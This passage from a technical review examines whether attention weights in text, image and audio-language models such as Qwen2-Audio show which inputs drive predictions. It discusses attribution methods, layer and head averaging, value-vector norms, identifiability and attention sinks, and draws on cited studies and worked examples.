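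Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, doubt that this third test shows much. An adversary that has to copy another model's mistakes will probably rely on similar patterns in the data, which limits how different its attention can become. If its weights do differ, nobody can tell whether they are a misleading explanation or a second valid one. A further problem follows from the first assumption in Jacovi and Goldberg's list. The adversary is a different network and may reach the same predictions in a different way, in which case a faithful method should give a different map. The search on each text avoids this problem by keeping the network fixed, but it inserts weights that the network didn't compute.

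The last test examines whether the weights contain useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and combines the results using fixed weights from another source. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| Learned by the simple network | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
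| Attention of the original LSTM | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| Attention of the trained adversary | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

The original attention weights helped the simple network more than weights it learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights, even though the adversary classified these texts about as well as the original model. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversary was also a poorer classifier there, with an F1 score of .690 against .775. On anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to a smaller difference between the two sets.

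This is good evidence that trained attention picks out words relevant to the task, but it does not show that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words. A set of weights could help another network find the right answer and still misrepresent how the first network reached its prediction. On the second requirement, the available alternatives therefore show that an attention map is not the only possible account of a prediction, but not that the original map is false. Other evidence is needed to show that the highlighted words affected the prediction, and the erasure tests suggest that they often affected it less than the weights imply.

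### Attribution methods and the sign of an effect

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. The goal in most papers in the dispute is to find which inputs mattered most for a prediction, and attribution methods (also called saliency methods) are designed to do this. These methods follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point within it, where each vector may already combine information from several inputs. Multiplying the gradient by the input needs only one forward and one backward pass, so saving computation is not much of a reason to prefer attention.

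Attribution has weaknesses too. When deleting a word or a sound lowers the score, the model may be reacting to the unfamiliar input. Bastings and Filippova also cite cases where some attribution methods gave unreliable results, and they doubt that any list of scores for individual tokens can fully explain a deep network. They consider research into what attention heads do worthwhile, but object to using attention weights as importance scores. They also cite work showing that models can be trained to put little attention weight on words they still use.

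Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. Suppose a film-review classifier gives a weight of .6 to "slow", which contributes −1 per unit of weight, and .4 to "moving", which contributes +2. The total is −.6 + .8 = .2, so the prediction is positive. A heat map would highlight "slow" most strongly, although it pushed against the prediction.

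Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They take the input feature $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight and remove it, then record the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means that the feature supported the prediction. The explanation fails the test if its weight and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so they fail whenever removing the most attended feature makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing features and report the following failure rates:

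| Explanation | Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | News topics (AG News) | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The image questions are the closest of these tasks to audio question answering, and there, removing the most attended region raised the model's confidence in its answer in two cases out of five. The rate would be about one in two if attention weights were unrelated to the direction of an effect and removals raised and lowered confidence equally often. Attention therefore gives some information about direction, but not much. The second method, which multiplies the attention weight by its gradient, succeeds partly because of how it was tested. One of the three ways of removing a feature is to set its attention weight to zero, and the method is a first-order estimate of the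 effect of doing that. Liu and colleagues also found that almost all methods failed more often in models with more layers.

A mathematical comparison explains why attention and attribution differ. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output. They compare its weights with the gradient and with LIME, a method that replaces random words with an "unknown" token and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For a text of distinct words and a single head, LIME's coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

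$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W\,(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha'_t v'_t),$$

where $v_t$ is the word's value vector, $W$ is the output layer, and $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the weight and value vector that the "unknown" token would have in that position. The attention weight appears in this formula, but so do the content that it scales and the layer that reads that content. If $W v_t = 0$, the word contributes nothing to the output, however large its weight. $W v_t$ can also be negative, which gives the missing sign.

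The gradient also contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor, so some correlation between the gradient and $\alpha_t$ follows from the algebra in this model. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this correlation may not hold in deeper models. This also weakens Jain and Wallace's first requirement, because even a high correlation with the gradient could result from the model being shallow.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that earlier formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect. They compute "efficient attention", which isolates the effective components of an attention matrix. From experiments on four datasets, they report that it provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting a model's output in tasks that require context. If they are right, attention does help explain the output, but their evidence is for a processed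 matrix and does not show that a heat map of raw weights is an explanation.

### From one attention layer to a thousand heads

The models in the 2019 dispute processed text and had one or two attention layers, whereas Qwen2-Audio has 1,024 heads in 32 layers and generates its answers word by word. How much of the dispute applies to Qwen2-Audio depends on the reason for each result.

The objection about mixing is stronger for audio-language models. In the text experiments, attention was a poor guide when the encoder had spread information across the whole text. Audio encoders such as Voxtral's also mix information across time, and the language model's own layers mix it further. The residual stream of a transformer works against this, because it carries each position's starting vector through every layer. Tutek and Šnajder proposed something similar for recurrent encoders, adding each word's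 input vector to the encoder's output to keep the two close together. Experiments would have to show how much of the starting vector is still recognisable in a middle layer.

The argument from alternative maps also becomes stronger. Jain and Wallace had to construct an adversarial second set of weights that suggested a different explanation for a prediction, but Qwen2-Audio computes a thousand sets in one run. Even in the small classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, the average over heads and the maximum over heads can yield very different explanations. In one review, both ranked "popular" as the most important word, which no other method did, although every method gave "questionable" a high score. Anyone who presents one head's map as an explanation therefore needs a reason for choosing that head other than that the map looks right, which only makes it plausible.

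In a deeper model, more layers can also discard or reverse what a head has moved. The classifiers' output layer received the attended content directly, but in a 32-layer transformer, content that a head moves in layer 10 passes through 22 more layers, any of which may cancel its effect. Liu and colleagues found that failure rates rose with added layers, which is consistent with this, although their models were much shallower than Qwen2-Audio.

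The finding that some models don't need learned attention applies much less to audio-language models that receive audio as inserted tokens. A BiLSTM can spread a summary of the text across its vectors before attention is applied, so weighting them equally loses little. In 2019 work discussed by Bastings and Filippova, Vashishth and colleagues found that random attention weights hardly affected text classification, while equal weights badly damaged machine translation. Audio-language models with inserted tokens are closer to the translation system, because information from the recording can reach the answer only through attention. Individual heads may still be unnecessary, and the exact weights within the recording may not matter if the encoder has spread information about the relevant sound over many tokens.

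Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside tasks on which learned attention made no difference. A researcher can likewise set aside individual audio questions that a model answers equally well, and with the same confidence, when silence replaces the recording. An attention map for such a question is weak evidence that the model uses the audio, however much weight the map shows on it.

The argument that many weightings give the same output is probably also weaker for language models. It is strongest when the output is a single number, but a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and substitute weights would have to reproduce all of those scores to leave the output unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that question answering on CNN articles, the most open-ended task in the original study, was difficult to manipulate by shuffling the weights. The argument regains some strength if a researcher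 records only which of four letters a model picks on a multiple-choice audio question. In free generation the difficulty is different, because almost anything might change the answer, and Serrano and Smith warn that a changed answer is then too coarse a measure. Both problems are reasons to compare the scores of particular answers.

Replacing weights is also harder to interpret in a deep model. In the classifiers, Jain and Wallace could change the attention while keeping every $h_t$ fixed. Changing a head in layer 5 of a transformer alters the residual stream and therefore the queries, keys and values of all later layers. Grimsley and colleagues argued on similar grounds in 2020 that attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can intervene on it while holding everything else constant. That conclusion seems too strong. A researcher can block attention to the recording in chosen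 layers, let the later layers respond, and measure the total effect on the answer. The result still wouldn't show what the original weights contributed on their own, since later heads may compensate for the missing information or fail because they receive unfamiliar input.

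## The share of attention that audio receives, by layer, head and generated token

The first step in inferring audio use from attention requires that the reported audio share fairly summarize the model's attention to its audio. For the same run, researchers can report the share for a single head, an average over heads, layers or generated words, or an average per audio token. These figures can suggest opposite conclusions about the same attention weights.

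### How to compute the share

For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and a query at position $i$, the audio share is the sum of the weights that the query gives to audio tokens:

$$s_{\ell h}(i) = \sum_{j \in \text{audio}} A_{\ell h}[i,j]$$

A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $LH$ of these numbers for every query position. Most published figures average them, and for a written answer they average again over the $T$ rows that produced its tokens:

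$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} s_{\ell h}(i)$$

Dividing $\bar{s}$ by the number of audio tokens gives the average weight per audio token, which researchers compare with the average weight per text token.

In an invented example, a prompt has 20 system tokens, 250 audio tokens (10 seconds of sound in Qwen2-Audio) and 30 question tokens, which receive .60, .25 and .15 of the attention, respectively. The average weight is then .03 for a system token, .001 for an audio token and .005 for a question token. One system position, an attention sink, holds .55 of the system tokens' .60. If we drop it, the remaining weights add up to .45, and the audio's .25 is about 56% of that total.

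| Summary | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Audio share | .25 | The recording plays a modest part |
| Audio share against question share | .25 to .15 | The recording matters more than the question |
| Average system token against average audio token | 30 to 1 | The model nearly ignores the recording |
| Average text token (system or question) against average audio token | 15 to 1 | Text dominates |
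| Audio share after dropping the largest system position | .56 | The recording dominates |

The per-token figure is useful for deciding which tokens to discard. It is a poor measure of how much a head draws on the whole recording, because the head takes a weighted sum of the value vectors at all the positions it attends to. If the 250 audio tokens have similar content, 250 weights of .001 can contribute as much of that content as a single weight of .25. Dropping the system position with the largest weight is reasonable only if that position contributes little content, which the weights alone can't show.

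### The effect of token counts

Per-token comparisons also depend on how much sound each audio token covers. At 80 milliseconds per token, the clip in the example would have 125 audio tokens, and with the same total share of attention, the ratio would fall from 30 to 1 to 15 to 1.

In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) divided the average attention weight of a text token in Qwen2-Audio by that of a non-text token. They call any ratio above 1 "text dominance", so the term describes attention rather than answers. On a test of emotion in speech, the ratio was 1.02 in the first two layers, 3.24 in the middle two and 1.16 in the last two. They then repeated the audio tokens until there were ten times as many, which added no new sound. The ratio in the middle layers rose to 10.10, and Wu and colleagues take results like this as evidence that redundant tokens increase text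 dominance.

But the audio's total share of the attention to the input must have grown in the middle layers, from .27 to roughly half. With ten times as many audio tokens, the ratio of attention on the audio to attention on the rest of the input would have risen tenfold if attention per token had stayed the same. It only tripled, but that was enough to raise the audio's share. A researcher who reported only totals would have concluded that the repetition made the model attend to the audio more.

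Park and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni-30B's attention to the same content presented as speech, as a picture of a page and as ordinary text. They used 40 passages, each with a multiple-choice question about it. The shares below are for attention from the text positions in layer 2.

| Form of the passage | Tokens (median) | Share of attention | Share per token | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
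| Speech | 1,170 | 10.16% | .0087% | 32 of 40 |
| Picture of a page | 1,080 | 4.36% | .0041% | 31 of 40 |
| Text | 318 | 25.87% | .0806% | 33 of 40 |

The text received about nine times as much attention per token as the speech, and the model did almost equally well with either. Park and colleagues did not run the questions without the passage, so some of the correct answers may be guesses. Still, there is no sign here that the model got less information from the passage when the passage's share of attention was lower. The share also depends on the prompt. In another experiment with the same model, layer and benchmark, but a different prompt and 100 passages, speech received 16.2 percent of the attention.

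### Low shares and the charge of neglect

Researchers often treat a low share of attention on audio as a fault. For example, *Pay More Attention To Audio* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes attention as favouring text in the layers where text and audio combine. It argues that this imbalance keeps models from fully using acoustic cues, and proposes raising the attention weights on audio.

One result from an image-language model makes this reading doubtful. Wu and colleagues sorted questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B into five groups by how strongly attention per token favoured text over the image. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 30 to 10 percent in the group that favoured text most, and raised it from 15 to 20 percent in the group that favoured text least. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model neglects images most when they are most needed. However, this also means that the image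 helped the model most where it received the least attention per token. The groups may differ in other ways, such as question length, and Wu and colleagues urge caution because they tested one model on one benchmark. They also describe their indices as diagnostic statistics rather than causal measures.

### Timestamp training and "grounding is listening"

Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Listen First, Then Answer* that "grounding is listening". They mean that a model trained to cite the right moments in a recording attends more to its audio tokens, and that this extra attention shows that it relies more on the sound.

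Jeong and colleagues began with speech clips from MMAU and asked "What is happening?", "What is the spoken text?" and "What are they doing?", which nobody can answer from the prompt alone. In a baseline model, the average system token received more than 15 times as much attention as the average audio token. The system prompt also dominated when they summed the attention over each group, so token counts don't fully explain the imbalance. Both figures treat the system prompt as a single block, so they don't show how much of its share goes to one attention sink.

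Jeong and colleagues infer that models use the recording too little, even when they answer correctly. Their choice of questions undermines this inference, because a model that correctly reports the words in a clip must have obtained them from the audio, whatever share of attention the audio receives. The attention profiles across layers were also nearly the same for all three questions, although transcribing speech and describing an activity require different information from the clip. The summed share therefore seems to be weak evidence of what the model takes from the recording.

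In the first of two training stages, the model receives a phrase from a recording and has to give its start and end times. Jeong and colleagues made about 268,000 such examples with a version of Whisper that estimates a time for every word. They measured success by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true segments by the total time they cover together. This figure rose from .23 to .72 for Qwen2.5-Omni and from .28 to .54 for Audio Flamingo 3. For one phrase spoken between 12.05 and 14.29 seconds, the model answered 18.96 to 21.6 before training and 12.02 to 14.34 after. This large improvement in locating speech was measured directly, without interpreting attention weights.

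The trained models also gave more attention to audio across many layers while writing the times. This training stage froze the language model's parameters and changed only the connector between the encoder and the language model, so the extra attention must come from changes in the audio vectors that the language model receives. Those vectors evidently became more useful for finding times, but the increase in attention doesn't show that the language model learned to use the recording more.

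In the second stage, reinforcement learning on about 47,000 questions rewards the model for a correct answer and for mentioning timestamps in its reasoning. The timestamp reward is highest for a single timestamped step, shrinks as the number of such steps grows, and is zero if there are none. The reward does not depend on whether the timestamps are correct.

Jeong and colleagues compare four versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. One of them learned from written reasoning without any timestamps.

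| Version | Share, all tokens | Share, reasoning | Share, answer | MMAU-mini speech | MMAR speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .0748 | .0790 | .0421 | 70.60% | 59.86% |
| First stage only | .0936 | .0952 | .0690 | 71.17% | 61.22% |
| Reasoning without timestamps | .0975 | .1032 | .0714 | 74.47% | 62.93% |
| Both stages | .1030 | .1138 | .0680 | 74.47% | 64.63% |

On MMAR, accuracy rises in the same order as the overall share, which supports their claim. The fully trained version also did best on their two other speech benchmarks. On MMAU-mini, however, the last two versions have the same accuracy, 74.47 percent, but different shares. The first stage produced two thirds of the total rise in the share but only 0.57 of the 3.87 points gained in accuracy. The version without timestamps has a higher overall share than the version trained only on timestamps, so more attention to audio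 is not specific to grounding. On the answer tokens, the version without timestamps also has a higher share than the fully trained version.

Accuracy measures audio use only indirectly, because a model can improve by guessing better from the question. Jeong and colleagues never remove the recording or block attention to it. Replacing the recording with silence for all four versions would have tested audio use directly. If a higher share of attention meant more reliance on the sound, the versions with higher shares should lose more accuracy without it.

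Their best evidence for better grounding comes from the models' written explanations. They transcribed each stretch of audio that a model cited and compared the transcript with the model's explanation. The similarity score was .27 for the original model and .56 after full training. A version trained by reinforcement learning without the timestamp reward scored only .22, although its accuracy was nearly the same as the full version's (74.2 versus 74.5 percent). The timestamps thus make the stated reasons easier to check against the recording, but the similarity scores don't show whether the model reached its answer through those reasons.

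### How the share changes as the answer grows

Every generated token joins the sequence and takes some of the attention in all later rows. In the invented example, if each generated token adds as much to the softmax's denominator as an average question token, the audio share falls from .25 to .17 after 100 generated tokens and to .10 after 300. An uncorrected share may therefore fall only because the text has grown longer. Wu and colleagues avoid this effect by rescaling the weights over the input tokens only.

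An average over the whole answer also mixes words that need the recording with words that don't. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) makes the same distinction for images, in four image-language models. Its main task combines a picture of a fruit with an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. The model has to answer with one sentence that begins "The fruit in the image is" and a second that gives the result of the puzzle. For every generated token, the paper averages the attention to each group of input tokens over all layers and heads. It then subtracts the group's mean over the whole dataset, so the plots show changes in attention rather than its level.

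Attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it wrote the number. When Gupta and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks also reversed. Attention to the instruction rose at the switch between tasks, while attention to previously generated tokens grew throughout. On questions about charts, attention to the image rose twice, once for each answer. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding that attention to images declines steadily during generation. The timing of a peak is only approximate, because attention to the image was also high one step later, when the model had just received the fruit's name as input.

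They then tested whether the peaks matter by blocking attention to the image from every later position while the model wrote particular words. The table gives the percentage of fruits each model named correctly.

| Model | No blocking | Blocked at the fruit's name | Blocked during the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1% | 31.1% | 69.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9% | 15.0% | 70.9% |
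| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8% | 37.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 69.5% |

The image mattered when the models named the fruit but hardly at all during "The fruit in the image is", even though that phrase mentions the image. Some answers were still correct despite the blocking because the models guessed common fruits or corrected themselves a few words later. This is good evidence that a rise in attention at a particular word can indicate that the model is using the input. It also shows that low average attention doesn't necessarily mean the input is unused, because only one word in a twenty-word answer may depend on the image.

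The size of the attention weights was a much worse guide. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the first token of the prompt was an attention sink: it received a large share of attention throughout, about 0.3 in one plotted example. Blocking it for the whole answer did no harm, and fruit accuracy rose slightly, from 64.9 to 71.1 percent in LLaVA-OneVision and from 64.8 to 67.0 percent in Qwen2.5-VL. For these models at least, it seems fair to leave the sink out when comparing inputs. Subtracting the mean also removes a sink, but it would hide any input that the model used steadily at every word.

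There is less evidence for audio. Jeong and colleagues plot one example at layer 14, in which attention to the audio rises when the model writes the digits of a timestamp. This resembles the peak at the fruit's name, but they didn't block that attention. In all four versions of the model, audio receives a smaller average share of attention from answer tokens than from the reasoning tokens before them. The share is 40 percent smaller in the fully trained version. The growing text probably accounts for some of this drop. The rest may be harmless if the answer draws on the model's own description of the sound.

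Several papers link longer reasoning to worse results on audio. According to *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), existing audio-language models did better with little or no reasoning and worse as the reasoning grew longer. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) calls the problem "Audio Perception Decay" and plots the audio attention ratio against the length of the reasoning. It argues that models gradually forget or invent sounds during long reasoning, but does not claim that long reasoning is harmful in itself. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (2026) found that accuracy fell with longer reasoning on audio questions but rose on questions about still images. It suggests only tentatively that the additional tokens dilute attention to the sound. Dilution alone cannot fully explain the result, because longer reasoning also adds competing tokens when the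 input is an image. Harder questions may also lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, which would produce the same correlation without any loss of attention. A better test would fix the question and the reasoning text, vary only the model's access to the audio at each point, and measure the change in the answer's score.

### What averages over layers and heads conceal

Gupta and colleagues defend their averages over layers by splitting the layers of two of the models into early, middle and late groups. The peaks were sharpest in the later layers and much flatter in the early ones, but in all three groups attention to the image rose above its usual level at the fruit's name, so averaging did not hide any difference in timing between the groups.

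Averaging over layers can misrepresent how much attention an input receives. In Wu and colleagues' values for Qwen2-Audio, which cover only six of its 32 layers, audio receives .52 of the attention to the input in the first two layers, .27 in the middle two and .49 in the last two. The mean is .43, well above the value for the middle layers. Someone who looked only at the middle layers, believing that audio and text combine mainly there, would conclude that the model favours text, while someone who looked at the first or last layers would see an almost even split.

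Averaging over heads hides even more because there are so many of them. In a model with 1,024 heads, one head that moves all its attention from text to audio raises the average by less than .001. An increase like the one Jeong and colleagues report, from .0748 to .1030, could come from 29 heads that switch completely or from a shift of under three percentage points in every head. These would be very different changes, and the second might make little difference to any answer. The average also gives the 20 heads that Glazer and colleagues single out no more weight than heads that attend mostly to a sink throughout a run.

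## Attention weight and the information it moves

Even if the reported share is fair, and a head really does give a tenth of its attention to the moment when a trumpet enters, little information may move from that moment to the answer. The attention weight only scales the vector that the head moves, so a large weight on a vector near zero moves almost nothing. The second step of the inference from attention to audio use can therefore fail, because it treats the weight as a measure of how much information moves.

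### Weight times vector

A head's update to the residual stream at position $i$ is a sum with one term for each position it attends to:

$$y_i = \sum_{j} A[i,j]\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the attention step at position $j$. The matrix $W^V$ and the bias $b^V$ (which some models omit) turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ maps the value vector back into the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring the length, or norm, of each term, $\|A[i,j]\, f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. An invented row with three positions shows the difference:

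| Position | Weight | Norm of $f(x_j)$ | Norm of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | .8 | 0.1 | .08 |
| Audio token | .1 | 2 | .20 |
| Question token | .1 | 1 | .10 |

By weight, the audio token accounts for 10 percent of this row. By the norm of the terms, it accounts for 53 percent.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested their measure on BERT, a text model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Punctuation and the special tokens that mark the start and end of passages received very large weights, but their terms were generally small. For the end marker, the rank correlation between weight and norm was −.69, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was large. For ordinary words the correlation was only −.06. Within a head, the norm typically differed from its average by about a fifth, much less than attention weights can vary. Correcting for the norm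 therefore matters most for special tokens, and may often leave a ranking of ordinary words by weight largely unchanged.

BERT also seems to discount common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than smaller attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of .75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (.06). If audio-language models treat steady background noise the same way, a map of attention weights would make the noise look more important than it is.

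The norm can also mislead. Two terms of length 0.2 that point in opposite directions cancel, although each looks important by its norm. A long vector may also be the same for every recording. If the vectors at all audio positions share a component of length 2, and the part that depends on the sound has length 0.1, the norm mostly measures the shared component. A researcher could first subtract the average vector over many recordings to isolate the part that varies with the sound.

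It also matters whether the vector at second 12 still represents the sound at second 12. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position in BERT. The contribution of the input word at that position fell with every layer but usually remained larger than any other word's. This is mildly encouraging for attention maps, though an audio encoder has already mixed sounds from different times before the language model's first layer.

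Equal weights can also fall on very different content. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked Audio Flamingo 3 to describe 495 short clips and sorted the sounds it named into real and hallucinated ones using reference descriptions. In layers 15 to 22, where attention to audio was highest, the two groups received similar amounts of attention. They then searched for text whose internal vectors in the same language model were closest to those at the most attended audio positions. In their main example, the text they found for "water flows" fitted the description, but the text for a bleating goat that wasn't in the clip did not.

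Silencing the ten positions that received the most attention for the goat removed it from the description, but also removed the water, which was real. The invented goat seems to have depended on the recording. The attention led to a stretch of sound that affected the output, but the model misidentified that sound. The labels are imperfect because a reference description may omit a faint sound that the model correctly reported.

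### Different weights with the same output

An attention head can produce the same output from different weights. For example, if each value vector is a single number and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights .2, .6 and .2 give an output of 2, and so do .4, .2 and .4. A reader would pick out the middle token from the first map and the two outer tokens from the second, but every later computation would be identical.

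Brunner and colleagues prove that this happens in any head when the sequence is long enough. Let $n$ be the number of positions, $d_v$ the length of the value vectors, and $T$ the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ (without the bias). A row of weights $a$ gives the output $aT$. A change $\tilde{a}$ to the weights leaves the output as it was if

$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0,$$

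where the second condition keeps the sum of the weights at one. Every row of $T$ has passed through a value vector of $d_v$ numbers, so $T$ has at most $d_v$ independent rows. The changes that satisfy both conditions therefore form a space of at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. The new weights must not be negative either, but the softmax makes all the original weights positive, so any sufficiently small change is allowed. Once $n$ exceeds $d_v + 1$, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output.

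According to Park and colleagues, a minute of speech takes up 750 to 1,500 tokens. If each value vector has 128 numbers, the attention weights for a minute of audio can change in at least 621 to 1,371 independent directions without affecting the head's output. At 40 milliseconds per token, a clip exceeds 129 tokens after just over five seconds, so this applies to most recordings that researchers use.

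Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 numbers, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. The large peak on the end marker in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with the small norms Kobayashi and colleagues found for the same token.

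Two later papers respond to this result. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues analysed only how a head combines value vectors, not how it computes the weights, and argues that the size of the key vectors matters too. This objection is substantial because, for a given set of keys, all 1,500 scores in a row depend on a single query of perhaps 128 numbers, so the head could not produce most of the alternative weights, whatever the query. Naim and Asher object that effective attention need not be a probability distribution, since some of its weights can be negative. They propose "efficient attention", which is meant to restore a unique set of weights that still sum to one.

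Some of the detail in a long attention map may therefore have had no effect on the output, although, as with the alternative weights in the text classifiers, this does not make the map false. Fine timing is probably the least reliable part. If the vectors for 12.00 and 12.04 seconds are nearly the same, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the output, so we can infer little from a narrow peak at either moment.

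### Why models have attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In Llama-2-7B, an open text model, they found that beyond the first two layers the heads attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. They attribute this to the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the query. The surplus weight has to go somewhere, and they argue that it goes to the first token because every later position can attend to it.

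"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested whether the content of the opening tokens matters by having Llama-2-13B read a book. When the model kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, almost as good. The model needed some tokens at the start to attend to, but their content mattered little.

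A causal mask also prevents the first token in a language model from containing information about the recording, because that token can attend only to itself. Its vectors in every layer are therefore the same for every clip that follows the same opening token. The attention weight on it may still vary with the sound, since a later token's query can depend on the audio, but the value vector it supplies stays the same.

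Sink tokens also have unusually large values in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few "massive activations", numbers in the models' internal vectors up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the input, and attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as indispensable bias terms, constants that the network adds to its computation regardless of the text. A common definition of a massive activation, restated in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

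A constant can strongly affect how a network works even though it carries no information about the input. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, show this for models that take video and sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the heads that attended strongly to the sink were not all redundant, even though the sink's value vectors were short, as expected. The researchers removed heads one at a time and tested the model on questions in which sound can mislead it about the picture. Removing one head with a sink score of .76 raised accuracy by 0.88 percentage points, while removing another with a score of .78 lowered it by 3.43.

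They also set the largest dimension of the sink's key to zero, which shifted most of the sink's attention to other tokens. Accuracy on DailyOmni, a test about everyday videos, fell from 54.14 to 48.62 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.71 to 37.76 percent for a second model. But Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the first token in two image-language models during a short answer, and performance did not drop, so the importance of a sink seems to depend on the model and the task. In either case, it's misleading to read attention to the sink as a preference for the text of the system prompt.

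### Sinks on image and audio tokens

Leaving out the first token would not remove every sink in image-language models. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that these models also give large weights to image tokens unrelated to the word in question. These tokens have very large activations in the same dimensions as the first token, while relevant image tokens do not. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), these sinks arise inside the language model, not the image encoder.

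Sink tokens are hard to identify from their activations. Yoo and colleagues applied the test from *See What You Are Told* to Qwen2.5-Omni, and in the deeper layers it labelled most tokens as sinks, including tokens that showed a helicopter when the question was whether a helicopter was visible. The stricter definition of massive activations usually picked out one token per layer. A researcher who discards every token that the looser test labels a sink could therefore discard the evidence for the answer.

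*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of attention sinks for speech. Its system passes sound, lip movements or both to Llama 3.2 3B, which writes a transcript. The first token was a sink, and the other sinks were tokens with little meaning, including words of the prompt and the markers that open and close the audio and video. The first-token sink existed before the system was trained on speech, while the others appeared during that training.

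The vectors of these later sinks pointed in almost the same direction as the first token's vector. When Anand and colleagues rotated them towards the vector of an ordinary neighbouring token, the sinks and their massive activations vanished. Rotating an ordinary token's vector towards the first token's vector created a new sink. This is strong evidence that a token can draw attention because of its vector's direction alone, whatever sound or word it stands for.

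They then trained the system with a penalty for similarity to the first token. When the system averaged every 32 audio vectors into one, word error fell from 12.92 to 11.50 percent. When it averaged every four, the error barely changed (2.62 against 2.61 percent). The later sinks may increase errors mainly when there are few audio tokens. However, the penalty also makes tokens that aren't sinks less similar to the first one, so the improvement might not come only from removing sinks.

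Because these sinks fall on the opening and closing markers, the measured audio share depends on whether a researcher counts those markers as audio or text. A large weight on a marker looks like attention to sound if the markers count as audio, but like text dominance if they count as text.

Some audio tokens may be sinks. Park and colleagues tried dropping "the sink's column" from their attention measure on Voxtral and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. The measure covers only audio tokens, so the sink was presumably one of them. In Audio Flamingo 3's encoder, a small minority of audio tokens receives most of the attention. *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models* (2025) suggests that these tokens probably hold the most relevant information, but they could equally be sinks. To help tell which, one could check whether the peaks stay at the same positions across unrelated clips, or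 silence the sound at the peaks and measure how much the answer changes.

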